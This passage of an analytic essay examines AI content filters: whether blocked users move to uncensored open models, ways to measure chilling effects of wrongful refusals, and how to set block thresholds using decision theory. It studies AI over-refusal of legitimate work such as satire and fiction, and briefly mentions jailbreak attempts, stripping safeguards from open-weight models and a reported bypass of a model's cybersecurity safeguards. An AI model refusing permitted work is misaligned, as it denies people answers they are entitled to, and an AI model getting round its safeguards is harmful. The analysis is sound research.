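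Even perfect labels wouldn't show which users switched because they had been blocked. Someone using an uncensored chatbot might be a horror writer whom ChatGPT refused, a hobbyist who has never paid for an assistant, or a fraudster. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Garcia and colleagues link this growth to easier installation, which could attract people whether or not a filter had blocked them.

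Convenience also matters for less technical users. At least one company sells online access to uncensored models, including one for roleplay, so a blocked writer doesn't need a powerful computer or the knowledge to set up a model.

### Price, privacy and control

People have good reasons unrelated to refusals for choosing open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading closed ones. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies the committees examined used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Filters presumably block very little of that work, so growth in this kind of use is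 almost no evidence that blocked users are moving to unfiltered tools.

Hobbyists give more mixed reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, and found that members wanted control, privacy and unrestricted use. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. Someone with that much text to process would have a reason to switch even without filters.

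Privacy is particularly hard to separate from filtering as a reason for leaving, because running a model at home avoids both the company's filter and its record of the conversation. A user who left for fear of being watched would download the same model as one who left because of blocks.

The evidence on price is mixed. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 20.3% of paying ChatGPT users said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. On OpenRouter, though, models that cost 10% less had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Neither figure is conclusive. The first comes from 69 people answering a hypothetical question. The second compares different models, so the low quality of some cheap ones may make users seem less sensitive to price than they are.

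Roleplay and programming, the two biggest uses of OpenRouter, allow a somewhat better comparison. Both involve a lot of text at a median or lower cost per token, so both should attract people who want low prices. Yet closed models still handled most of the programming while they lost their majority in roleplay. Price alone doesn't explain that difference very well. Filters might, but so might quality, since a bad answer does more harm to a programmer than to someone playing an adventure game. Filters are therefore a plausible reason for people to choose open models for roleplay, but a weak explanation for the use of open models in general.

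### What leaving costs

How much a user gives up by switching depends on how good the alternative is. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Judged by benchmark scores, someone who switched completely in December would have a model roughly as capable as the best closed models at the start of September. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind, which matters to people whose employers don't allow Chinese models.

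When a filter blocks a request, the user can't get the best closed model's answer. They are left with a fallback answer or nothing, so an open model may well be an improvement. The open model's disadvantage appears when the user moves all their other requests to it too.

People who run a model at home usually give up more than three months of progress, because the top-ranked models are generally far too large for a laptop. Of the entries that Garcia and colleagues found, 41% were models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which ordinary computers can run. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't guarantee an answer. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

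Legitimate users who move to unfiltered tools may lose protection as well as quality. Some raters in the mental health study thought a refusal could help someone in distress in the long run. Someone who moves to an unfiltered companion app because it will write love scenes also turns to it when they are in distress, and it may have no safeguards for them. This loss is easy to miss because the user may be happier with the new app the rest of the time.

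### When harmful users can leave too

A filter prevents harm only if the people it blocks can't easily get the same help elsewhere. If it blocks 100 harmful requests and 80 of the senders get an equally useful answer from another model, it has prevented harm from at most 20 of the requests. Switching to other tools therefore reduces both the benefit of correct blocks and the harm done by wrong ones, which affects where a company should set its blocking threshold.

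Harmful users can probably switch to unfiltered tools most easily in cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026, an American AI company judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Anyone with a few thousand dollars for computing can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model like Zhipu's. The committee concludes that we can no longer assume such models trail the leading models by six months in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI disagrees only slightly, having put the gap at six to seven months in October.

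The committee also cites public reports about attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model, so a stricter filter on Claude or ChatGPT wouldn't have stopped the attacks.

Filters may still be of some use against criminals, though techtipsy comes close to arguing otherwise. Five months is a meaningful lead if companies use it to find and repair weaknesses first. Some people with harmful intentions are impulsive or unskilled and will give up after a block. The committee's warning is also about cyberattacks, and open models could be further behind in biology.

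The simple model of the decision to ask suggests that people who value the answer most are the most likely to switch. A determined attacker and a developer who urgently needs to close a security hole may therefore both move to the same open model when a filter blocks them. The filter would then mostly affect casual users, discouraging a few impulsive criminals and many more people with a rough idea for a thriller.

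## Measuring requests that are never made

Suppose an AI writing service receives 10,000 legitimate requests a month, 9,000 of them ordinary and 1,000 for political satire. Its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the ordinary requests and 20% of the satire, so its overall false-positive rate is 2.9%. If the satirists get tired of being blocked and cut back to 200 requests a month, the rate drops to about 1.4%, although the filter hasn't improved.

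| | Satire requests | Satire answered | Wrong blocks, all requests | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 800 | 290 of 10,000 | 2.9% |
| After | 200 | 160 | 130 of 9,200 | 1.4% |

The service now answers 640 fewer satire requests a month, more than three times the 200 it used to block. The filter would have allowed most of the missing requests.

The company can partly correct the rate by keeping the old mix of requests in the calculation, as statisticians do when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. With 90% ordinary requests and 10% satire, the rate is still 2.9%. But this correction fails if the remaining satire is milder than before. Suppose 600 of the original satire requests were gentle and the filter blocked 5% of them, while the other 400 were sharp and it blocked 42.5%. If users stop making the sharp requests but keep making the gentle ones,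 the rate for satire falls from 20% to 5%, and the corrected overall rate falls too.

Running a stored set of old requests through the current filter avoids this problem, because the set stays the same even when users stop asking. The company can then tell whether the filter has changed, but not how many requests users have stopped making. To estimate that number, it has to compare what people asked for with what they would have asked for if the filter hadn't wrongly blocked anything. Researchers who study surveillance and social media have tried several ways of making this kind of comparison.

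### Before and after a known date

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In the 2016 article *Chilling Effects*, Penney tested whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. Penney took the terrorism keywords from a government list for monitoring social media and found 48 matching Wikipedia articles, such as "Dirty bomb" and "Car bomb". To check that these topics worried people, Penney asked 415 online workers to rate them, for instance on whether they would delete their browser history after looking one up.

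Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell by about 19% after the leaks, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. A slow decline that began earlier could produce the same difference, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. This is called an interrupted time series:

views = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *ds*

Here *t* counts the months from the start of the data in January 2012, *D* is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and *s* counts the months since the leaks. The coefficient *b* is the trend before the leaks, *c* is the sudden jump, and *d* is the change in the trend.

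Penney estimated a sudden loss of 995,085 monthly views, about a third of May's total. Two wars in Gaza had caused huge spikes in views of the article on Hamas. Without that article, the loss was 693,617 views, or just under 25%, and monthly views went from rising by 41,421 a month to falling by 26,092 a month.

Views of all English Wikipedia articles also fell by about 15% that June, so the leaks could explain roughly 10 percentage points of the drop. Penney also compared the 30 most worrying terrorism articles with articles on less worrying subjects. The terrorism articles immediately lost 26% of their views, compared with 19% for articles on domestic security agencies and 2% for articles on infrastructure. With a correction for how each month's views depend on the previous month's, the drops were 25% for terrorism and 7% for security agencies. The gap between the two is therefore 7 or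 18 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Penney emphasises that the drop for terrorism was statistically significant and the drop for security agencies was not, but that doesn't test whether the two drops differ.

Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, disputed the results as an expert for the US government, which Wikipedia's parent foundation had sued over the surveillance. Penney was the foundation's expert. Salzberg's most serious objection is that views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the leaks.

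In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that the four topics with the highest worry ratings (improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate) fit the theory particularly well, since their page views rose until June and then dropped. But people would also look up all four after a bombing and gradually lose interest, so these topics are a poor way to tell the two explanations apart. Penney also compared models in which the break came in March, April, May or June, and preferred the June model. Salzberg objected that each model still assumed a single break and left out news events and the seasons. Wikipedia's readership normally dips in summer, when schools are closed.

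Another problem is that Penney's data included only desktop views, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out. Salzberg calculated that mobile views grew from about 12% of the total to 32% during the study. If total views had stayed constant, desktop views would have fallen by 23%, from 88 to 68 of every 100, even if nobody had avoided any articles. The shift to mobile could explain much of the long decline, but hardly a sudden drop in one month. After a rough correction for mobile use, Salzberg found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their level in 2012 to 2014.

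The evidence for a lasting chilling effect on Wikipedia is therefore weak. A short-term effect in June 2013 is more plausible, since the infrastructure articles barely changed, but the Boston bombing makes the size of that effect very uncertain.

An AI company could apply the same method to a filter change by counting weekly attempts per 1,000 users, separately for satire, crime fiction, biology homework and so on. It would need the genre, date and account for every attempt, blocked or not, and at least two years of data to account for seasonal changes. It should also follow a fixed group of accounts that were active before the change and count any that leave as making zero attempts, because counting only current users would leave out the people the filter discouraged most.

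If a stricter filter had a chilling effect, requests in the genres it blocks would fall, while requests for recipes or translation would change little. The fall would probably be gradual, because most users discover a stricter filter only when it blocks them. In Penney's formula, *d* would therefore matter more than *c*, unless the new filter made the news.

The end of an election campaign, a price rise or a rival's new model can reduce satire requests at the same time as a filter change. Companies also tend to tighten filters in response to a scandal or an attack, and the event itself may change what people ask for, as the Boston bombing probably did. The simplest safeguard is to plot requests for the weeks before the filter change. If they were already falling, the filter can't have caused the whole decline.

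### Comparing sensitive and neutral subjects

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the effect of the same leaks on Google searches. They collected weekly data on 282 search terms in the US and its ten largest trading partners throughout 2013. Almost 6,000 online workers rated how likely the terms were to get somebody into trouble with the US government or embarrass them in front of a friend. The researchers used Google's most popular searches of the year as a neutral comparison.

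Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% across the 11 countries. Outside the US, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell. The year before, Tucker had reported a fall of about 5% for government-sensitive terms in the US, in a letter that appears in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014). StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a press claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration", and described the change as small but definite. "Definite" may be too confident, because Salzberg points out that a 2017 version of the study, with more variables in the model, appears to have found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

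Comparing sensitive with neutral terms controls for events that affect all searches equally, such as a holiday, but not for events that affect only the sensitive ones, such as a bombing. Marthews and Tucker did, however, check their results against the amount of news coverage.

Google reports a term's popularity relative to all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100, so these data have the same weakness as the roleplay shares on OpenRouter. If a term's share falls by 5% while total searches grow by 10%, people are searching for it about 4.5% more often. An AI company should therefore track the number of requests of each type as well as their share of the total.

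Some people may have moved their sensitive searches to another search engine. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. That share is too small to explain a 10% fall across all searches, but it might explain part of a fall in a few rare ones. AI users have far better alternatives than searchers had in 2013, so a fall in requests at one AI company is weaker evidence that people stopped writing than a fall in Google searches was that people stopped searching.

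A staggered rollout can improve on the comparison between subjects. The company gives a new filter to a randomly chosen half of its accounts, and to the rest two or three months later. Suppose the new filter is looser, and weekly satire attempts rise from 20 to 26 per 1,000 users in the first half, but also from 21 to 23 in the other half because of an election. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 6 − 2 = 4 weekly attempts per 1,000 users. If recipe requests grew equally in both halves, that would support the result.

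The company needs the date each account got the new filter and weekly counts of attempts by genre. The four extra attempts under the new filter would be evidence that the old one had discouraged people, provided each is a new piece of work and not another try at a blocked one. Random assignment controls for elections, prices and school terms, because they affect both halves of the accounts. If the company rolls the filter out by country instead, a local scandal can change what people write there, and that change can be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

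Publicity is harder to deal with. If news of the relaxed filter spreads, satirists in the half whose filter hasn't changed may also start asking again, and the comparison will underestimate the effect. But if the change is unannounced, people who gave up after an early block have no reason to try again, so satire requests may stay flat even if the old filter had discouraged thousands of people. A company that sees no increase within a few weeks therefore can't conclude that nobody was holding back.

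### Just above and just below the threshold

In 2023, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West published a study of 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's moderation system scores comments and deletes or hides those above a threshold. The study compared comments just above the threshold with those just below it. These comments are nearly the same, so any sudden difference in what happens next is probably due to the moderation. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

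Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of 20 comments or fewer, including rule-breaking by other people. The deletion also affected the commenter's rule-breaking for longer than it affected how much they commented. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that users were deterred from breaking the rules but not from commenting. Hiding comments had small effects that could easily have been due to chance.

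This result counts against the idea that every removal drives people away. However, the study measured rule-breaking by the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. By that measure, someone who stopped insulting people would count as improved, and so would someone who dropped a harmless dialect word that the system kept misreading. The results therefore can't distinguish better conduct from the conformity that Penney describes.

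In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert reported that users who were told why a post was removed had lower odds of having a later post removed than users who were told nothing. Explanations from automated accounts worked about as well as those from humans. Moderators may be more likely to explain removals to people who seem willing to learn, so some of the difference might have existed without the explanations. The findings still suggest that a filter's notice could affect later requests, even if no human writes it.

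AI companies could use thresholds in the same way. If a filter blocks every request that scores above 0.8, the company can compare users whose requests scored 0.81 with users whose requests scored 0.79. Filters' consistency helps with this comparison, although it makes Kireyev's method hard to use on them.

In practice, some requests above the threshold may get through because the account has an exemption. The estimate then has to allow for this:

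effect of a block = (later requests above − later requests below) / (share blocked above − share blocked below)

Suppose users just below the threshold make an average of 4.0 further satire requests in the next three months, and users just above it make 3.4. The filter blocked 60% of the requests just above the threshold and none just below. Each block then prevented 0.6/0.6 = 1 later request on average. If the number of later requests has a standard deviation of about 6 across users, the company would need a couple of thousand users on each side to be reasonably sure that the gap wasn't due to chance. A large company could find that many for popular genres, but a small one probably couldn't.

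The company would need to store exact scores for both passed and blocked requests, and link them to the same user's later requests. It would also need people to read a sample of requests near the threshold and judge which were legitimate. If the requests users stopped making were mostly for abusive text, the filter was working as intended. A chilling effect would be a drop in legitimate requests, including those that would have scored far below the threshold.

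Several things could distort the comparison:

- A blocked user may reword a request until it scores 0.79. That user then appears in the unblocked group despite having just been blocked. Using only each user's first request on a subject reduces the problem, and an unusual pile-up of requests just below 0.8 would reveal it.
- A user who gets the first scene of a play will often ask for the second. The blocked user has no first scene to continue, so the company should count new projects instead of follow-ups.
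- If the same score also triggers an account warning, the comparison measures the warning and the block together.

Even a perfect comparison of users on either side of the threshold would measure only the effect of being blocked. Both groups have heard the same jokes about the filter, and people who never asked because of those jokes have no score, so the comparison leaves them out. The result also applies only to requests near the threshold. Someone whose harmless request scores 0.99 may react differently from someone who knows their request was borderline.

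### Asking people what they meant to write

A panel survey could include people who never make the request. Researchers would recruit a random sample of the public, including people who have stopped using AI, and contact them at random times over several weeks. Each time, participants would record what they last wanted to write or find out, whether they considered using AI, what they typed, if anything, and where they ended up taking the task. A pilot study has already collected users' notes alongside their chats, but the panel's notes would have to start with what the person wanted to do, whether or not a chat followed.

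The last question matters because a company can't answer it from its own records. Penney similarly acknowledges that there was no way to know whether people who avoided a Wikipedia article read the same material elsewhere. Three novelists might each decide not to ask their usual assistant for a torture scene. One writes it unaided, another uses an open-weight model, and the third leaves it out of the book. The company receives no request in any of these cases, so it can't tell that only the third novelist gave up the scene.

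In a panel study, a chilling effect would appear as a legitimate request that someone withheld or softened because they expected a block. Participants might have had other reasons, such as privacy or the poor quality of earlier answers, so researchers should ask about those before mentioning filters. Participants who know that a researcher will read their notes may also leave out the same ideas they would hesitate to type into a chatbot. Letting them record only the request's genre and their reason, not its text, would reduce this problem but make the answers harder to check.

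Surveys are cheaper and can measure how often people expect a block, which logs don't record. A researcher might ask users how many of 100 ordinary requests for political satire their assistant would refuse, and then send it 100 such requests. If users guess 30 and the assistant refuses 2, its reputation for refusing may be preventing more satire than its filter does.

Such a gap isn't yet a chilling effect, because people don't always act on their beliefs, but surveys can also ask about behaviour directly. Marthews and Tucker report that in a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the Snowden leaks. However, writers who answer a free-speech organisation's survey are probably more worried than most people, and respondents who report no change may have become more careful without noticing.

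Finding that people who expect more blocks send fewer requests wouldn't show that the expectation deters them. Someone with no interest in satire has no reason to know how the filter treats it, and may overestimate the block rate. A better test is to tell a random half of the users the true rate and compare what the two halves request over the next few months. If satire requests rise more among those told that the rate is 2%, an exaggerated fear of blocks was holding some of them back.

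A message about satire might also prompt requests simply by advertising the genre. To rule this out, the company could send the other half a message that mentions satire but not the filter. The experiment needs only a measured block rate, a way to send messages and counts of later requests by genre. It doesn't require the company to answer anything it would otherwise block, so it is probably the easiest of these tests to justify.

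### Which refusals a company can randomise

Experiments on the filter itself are harder to run. Kireyev explains that companies routinely test different prompts on different users, but testing a refusal policy means deliberately answering risky requests they would normally refuse. Businesses that build on another company's model often can't run such a test because they don't control when the model refuses, and no one can run one on a model that has been withdrawn. Kireyev still prefers an experiment where one is possible, because it estimates the average effect of a new policy on the users who take part.

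To avoid answering anything dangerous, the company could instead block harmless requests at random. But some people might give up on the tool for good after one early wrongful block, and a random refusal could seriously harm somebody in distress.

A better option is to experiment on the safety margin, the requests that the company blocks even though it believes most are harmless. It could answer these requests for a random half of users. Nobody in the experiment would face more blocks than before, and the added risk would be limited. If the margin contains 10,000 requests a month and one in 1,000 is harmful, answering half of them would let through about five harmful requests a month. The same experiment on 10,000 requests that the filter rates as clearly dangerous, where perhaps one in ten is harmful, would let through about 500.

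Whether five is acceptable depends on the subject. It is probably worth letting through five cruel jokes about a politician to learn how many satirists the filter discourages. But five useful answers about making a virus more infectious could cause a catastrophe, so a company would have to be very sure of its estimate before running this experiment on its biology filter. The experiment is therefore easiest to defend for comedy, fiction and political writing. For virology, the company could vary only what happens after a block. Some users might get a bare refusal, some a category and a short explanation, and others an answer from a less capable model that the company already considers safe for these requests.

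The company should randomly assign whole accounts rather than individual requests, and keep each account in the same group for several months. If it randomizes each request, every user gets a mixture of blocks and answers, and nobody learns what a more permissive filter is like. It should also include only accounts that existed before the experiment, because otherwise an attacker could keep opening new ones until one landed in the permissive group.

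To analyse the results, the company needs to know each account's group, its later requests by genre, and which of those requests human reviewers judged legitimate. The clearest sign of an existing chilling effect would be users with the looser filter starting more new projects in the affected genre and gradually writing less cautiously. But better answers can also encourage people to ask for more, even if they never feared a block. Asking a sample from both groups what they expect the filter to do would help separate the two explanations.

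Asking users for consent could distort the results, because those who know about the experiment may test the filter's limits out of curiosity. Keeping it secret would be hard to justify after the anger over Fable 5's hidden safeguard. A reasonable compromise would be to announce that filter settings vary between accounts, without telling users which setting they have, and let them opt out.

### The privacy cost of counting

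Most of these methods require a record of each person's requests over months. Such a record could show who writes satire about which minister, who is worried about a sexual problem and who stopped asking about abortion after a block. Employees could misuse it, hackers could steal it and a government could demand it. Knowing about the record might also discourage people from asking, which is the effect that Penney looked for, as did Marthews and Tucker. A company that tracked sensitive requests closely could therefore cause some of the self-censorship it was trying to measure.

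The company can count requests without keeping their text, though. It can label each request when it arrives, add one to the account's weekly count for that genre and delete the words on its normal schedule. Anthropic's promise to delete business customers' data after 30 days would rule out a year-long comparison of prompts, but not necessarily of anonymous weekly totals. However, nobody can correct the labels once the text is deleted. If the company improves its genre classifier in June, a jump in "satire" that month may only mean that the new version recognises more of it. Running the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks would show how much the new version raises the count.

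For published totals, the company could use differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count so that one person's requests barely affect it. If each user can add at most ten requests to a weekly total, a fairly strict setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. A fall in satire requests from 1,000 to 200 would still be obvious, but the noise would hide a fall from 12 to 5. The method therefore protects people in small groups partly by hiding changes in what they request. To study a group such as poets who write in a minority language, the company might need a volunteer panel instead.

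Threshold comparisons and experiments need data on individual accounts, at least temporarily. The company could replace account names with random codes, keep the scores for only a few months and let an outside researcher analyze the data without taking a copy. Users would still have to trust the company, as they already do when they type a prompt.

### Figures a developer could publish

A developer could publish most of the useful results without revealing any prompts or exact thresholds. For each broad genre, these figures would help the most:

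- weekly attempts per 1,000 accounts, for a fixed group of accounts that includes people who have left, with the dates of all changes to filters, prices and models
- the share of requests that the filter blocks or sends to a fallback model, both in current traffic and in a stored set of older requests
- the share of those blocks that human reviewers consider harmless, with deliberate blocks in the safety margin listed separately
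- the miss rate on a stored set of harmful requests, so that readers can tell a better filter from a looser one
- the difference in later legitimate requests between users just above and just below the threshold, with its margin of error
- the block rate that users expect, next to the measured rate, from a yearly survey that includes former users

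## Setting the threshold when blocks change behaviour

When a company sets a filter's threshold, it chooses how many legitimate requests it will block to stop one harmful one. Decision theory has a standard rule for this, which doctors in effect use when they decide whether a test result justifies treatment. Blocks change what people send, but the rule assumes that requests stay the same whatever the filter does. A few guesses about how people respond are enough to adjust it.

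### The rule for a single request

Let *q* be the probability that a request is harmful, *F* the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss. Blocking the request costs (1 − *q*)*F* on average, and answering it costs *qM*. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

We can measure the harm of both errors in lost useful answers, so *F* is 1 if a false positive deprives the user of one answer. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The filter should then block a request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, even though 4,999 of every 5,000 such blocks will be wrong.

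Such a low cut-off can justify blocking almost everything. In the earlier biological weapons example, 100 of every million requests were harmful, so the average request had a 0.0001 chance of being harmful, almost exactly the cut-off. Answering all the requests would do as much harm as 1,000,000 wrong blocks, and blocking them all would cause 999,900 wrong blocks. With these numbers, a filter should block any request it can't recognise as safer than average, which is roughly how Anthropic treated biology when it launched Fable 5.

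The cut-off is a probability, but the threshold is a score, and a score of 0.8 needn't mean an 80% chance of harm. To convert between them, the developer has to label a sample of requests at each score and count how many are harmful. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a guide to classifiers that grade AI output, warns that people use the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities, that default would make sense only if letting a harmful request through were as bad as blocking a harmless one.

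### Adding what people do next

Suppose each false positive also leads people to drop three legitimate requests worth 1 each, where three is an invented figure. *F* is then 4, and the cut-off rises to about 0.0004. Kireyev's clear losses, of 3 to 17 percentage points, imply far less than one lost message per refusal within a conversation, but they leave out the requests that users don't make later.

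If harmful users could get 80% of the same help elsewhere, displacement would reduce *M* to 2,000 and raise the cut-off to about 0.002. But if legitimate users also recovered 80% of their loss by going elsewhere, *F* would fall from 4 to 0.8 and the cut-off would return to 0.0004. Displacement is therefore a reason to loosen a filter only when harmful users find substitutes more easily than legitimate users do. That seems likely where the legitimate users are mostly students and employees who have to use one approved tool.

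Blocks can also deter harmful attempts, which favours a stricter filter. If each correct block makes the sender abandon one more harmful request that the filter would have missed, the block prevents twice as much harm, so *M* rises from 2,000 to 4,000 and the cut-off falls to about 0.001. Abandoned requests that the filter would have caught anyway don't raise *M*. Some people react in the opposite way. In Kireyev's logs, a fifth of the messages that followed refusals were jailbreak attempts or escalations.

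To see what these cut-offs mean for users, suppose a service receives a million requests. A thousand of them each have a 7.5% chance of being harmful, 10,000 each have a 0.15% chance, 40,000 each have a 0.02% chance, and the rest have almost no chance. In total, about 100 requests are harmful.

| Assumption added | *F* | *M* | Cut-off | Requests blocked | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
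| None | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 51,000 | 98 |
| False positives deter legitimate requests | 4 | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 11,000 | 90 |
| 80% of the harmful help is available elsewhere | 4 | 2,000 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Correct blocks deter harmful requests | 4 | 4,000 | 0.001 | 11,000 | 90 |

Between the first row and the third, the number of blocks falls by 98%, while the number of harmful requests caught falls by less than a quarter. Real traffic wouldn't divide into such neat bands, but filters often face a similar choice because the last few harmful requests are hidden among very many harmless ones.

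### How much depends on the cost of a miss

For a rare disaster, *M* is the chance that one missed request contributes to it, multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose the disaster would be as bad as losing 10 billion useful answers. The cut-off then depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure:

| Chance that a miss leads to the disaster | *M* | Cut-off when *F* = 1 | Cut-off when *F* = 4 |
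|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.038 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 |

Sensible experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about that chance. The chilling effect in this example changes the threshold by a factor of only four, so even a perfect measurement of the effect would rarely settle where to set the threshold for a biology filter. The effect matters much more where people roughly agree on *M*, as they might for an insulting joke.

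*F* is also uncertain in biology. Anthropic thinks AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. If one wrong block in a million delayed a medical advance worth 10 million answers, that alone would raise the average harm from a wrong block by the value of 10 answers, more than the chilling effect adds here.

### Kaplow's argument about courts

The adjusted rule still starts from the chance that a particular request is harmful. Kaplow (2012), an economist and legal scholar, argues in *Burden of Proof* that this is the wrong starting point for many legal decisions. He asks how strong the evidence should be before a court holds somebody liable. When an authority licenses a driver or approves a drug, it is deciding what may happen next, so a rule like *F*/(*F* + *M*) fits reasonably well. When a court punishes a past act, the harm has already happened. The punishment is useful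 mainly because people expect it, so the best standard of proof depends on how they respond.

In Kaplow's analysis, a court should accept slightly weaker evidence if

harmful acts deterred × (harm − benefit to the offender) > benign acts chilled × benefit of each act.

The number of acts deterred depends on how many people are close to changing their minds. In one of Kaplow's examples, accepting weaker evidence raises the expected punishment for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This newly deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act. If the act does 300 of harm to others, preventing it is worth about 195, the harm minus the person's gain. The expected punishment for a benign act that looks similar also rises, from 10 to 12, so the benign acts deterred are worth about 11 each.

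Suppose accepting weaker evidence deters 10 harmful acts and chills 100 benign ones. The gain is 1,950 and the loss is 1,100, so the court should accept it. If it deters only five harmful acts, the gain is 975 and the court shouldn't. Kaplow counts seven factors that matter here, and the probability that a given defendant is guilty isn't among them. By the same reasoning, two filters with identical error rates might need different thresholds if one filter's users give up more easily.

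Kaplow also shows that some popular targets are misleading. A filter that deterred every harmful request would have a precision of zero, since all its remaining blocks would be wrong. Loosening a filter can also increase the number of wrong blocks, because more legitimate users return. If a filter blocks 20% of 200 legitimate satire requests, it makes 40 wrong blocks. If the company then loosens it to block only 10%, and satirists send 1,000 requests, wrong blocks rise to 100, but answered requests rise from 160 to 900. A manager whose bonus depended on the number of wrong blocks would therefore have an incentive to keep the satirists away.

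One part of the argument favours strict filters. People give up their least valuable acts first, so when mistaken punishments are rare, each act they give up is worth little. The simple model of the decision to ask leads to the same conclusion. If the three requests lost after each false positive were worth 0.2 each instead of 1, *F* would be 1.6 instead of 4.

Kaplow intended the theory to apply beyond courts, and *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* mentions private decisions such as firing an employee or launching a product. A filter corresponds to what *Burden of Proof* calls a mixed case, because a block stops the request itself and also affects later ones. For such cases, Kaplow advises adding up the harms and benefits of both effects.

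### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Because a blocked user can reword the request, blocks probably deter determined attackers much less than convictions deter offenders. A company therefore shouldn't add much to *M* for deterrence unless it has evidence that its blocks deter attackers.

In Kaplow's model, potential offenders know what punishment to expect, so raising the standard of proof reverses the effects of lowering it. Filter users have to guess what will be blocked, and those who gave up after an early block may never hear that the filter has changed, so loosening it won't undo all the damage.

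Kaplow also assumes that the benefit of a harmless act goes to the person who does it. Satire and medical research mostly benefit other people, which weakens the argument that chilled requests are worth little.

Finally, a classifier's mistakes can affect a company differently from society. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same tasks, so by the reasoning about displacement, a miss of this kind added almost no harm. Yet the report led to the export controls and then to July's stricter cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. For Anthropic, a miss presumably also risked another suspension, and that risk has little to do with the harm an attacker could cause.

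### Catastrophe and satire

Anthropic makes its fullest case for accepting many false positives in biology, where legitimate research often involves dangerous material. Scientists who make live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and those who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers can therefore pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It also believes that Fable 5 could give attackers capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere, which leaves little reason to reduce *M* for displacement. If a miss could be catastrophic and harmful requests look like legitimate ones, following the rule means blocking a great many legitimate requests.

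This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't limit how much can be blocked. A large enough *M* would justify blocking school biology, and a company that picks a large *M* doesn't have to prove that it is right. The argument also depends on the help being unavailable elsewhere, which can stop being true within months.

The same rule protects expression when a miss does little harm. Suppose a limerick about a minister, if it is plain abuse, does enough harm to cancel out the value of two useful answers. With *F* at 4, the cut-off is 4/6, or about 0.67, so the filter should block the limerick only if it is at least twice as likely to be abuse as not. Without the chilling effect, *F* would be 1 and the cut-off would be 0.33, so evidence about what satirists do after a block could change the decision here.

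In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a classifier that screens Airbnb content for violations of the company's rules on transparent pricing. They want high precision because a false positive keeps legitimate content off the site.

A single threshold for biology and satire would work badly for both. With a compromise cut-off of 0.02, a biology request with a 1% chance of being harmful would get through. If *M* is 10,000, the expected loss from allowing it is 100, compared with about 4 from blocking it. A satire request with a 5% chance of being abusive would be blocked, at an expected loss of 3.8, to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

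Thresholds should depend on the kind of harm, though, not the genre. A request for a working toxin recipe should face the threshold for biology requests, even if the recipe is for a thriller. A credible threat against a politician needs a lower cut-off than an insult, even if both are in poems.

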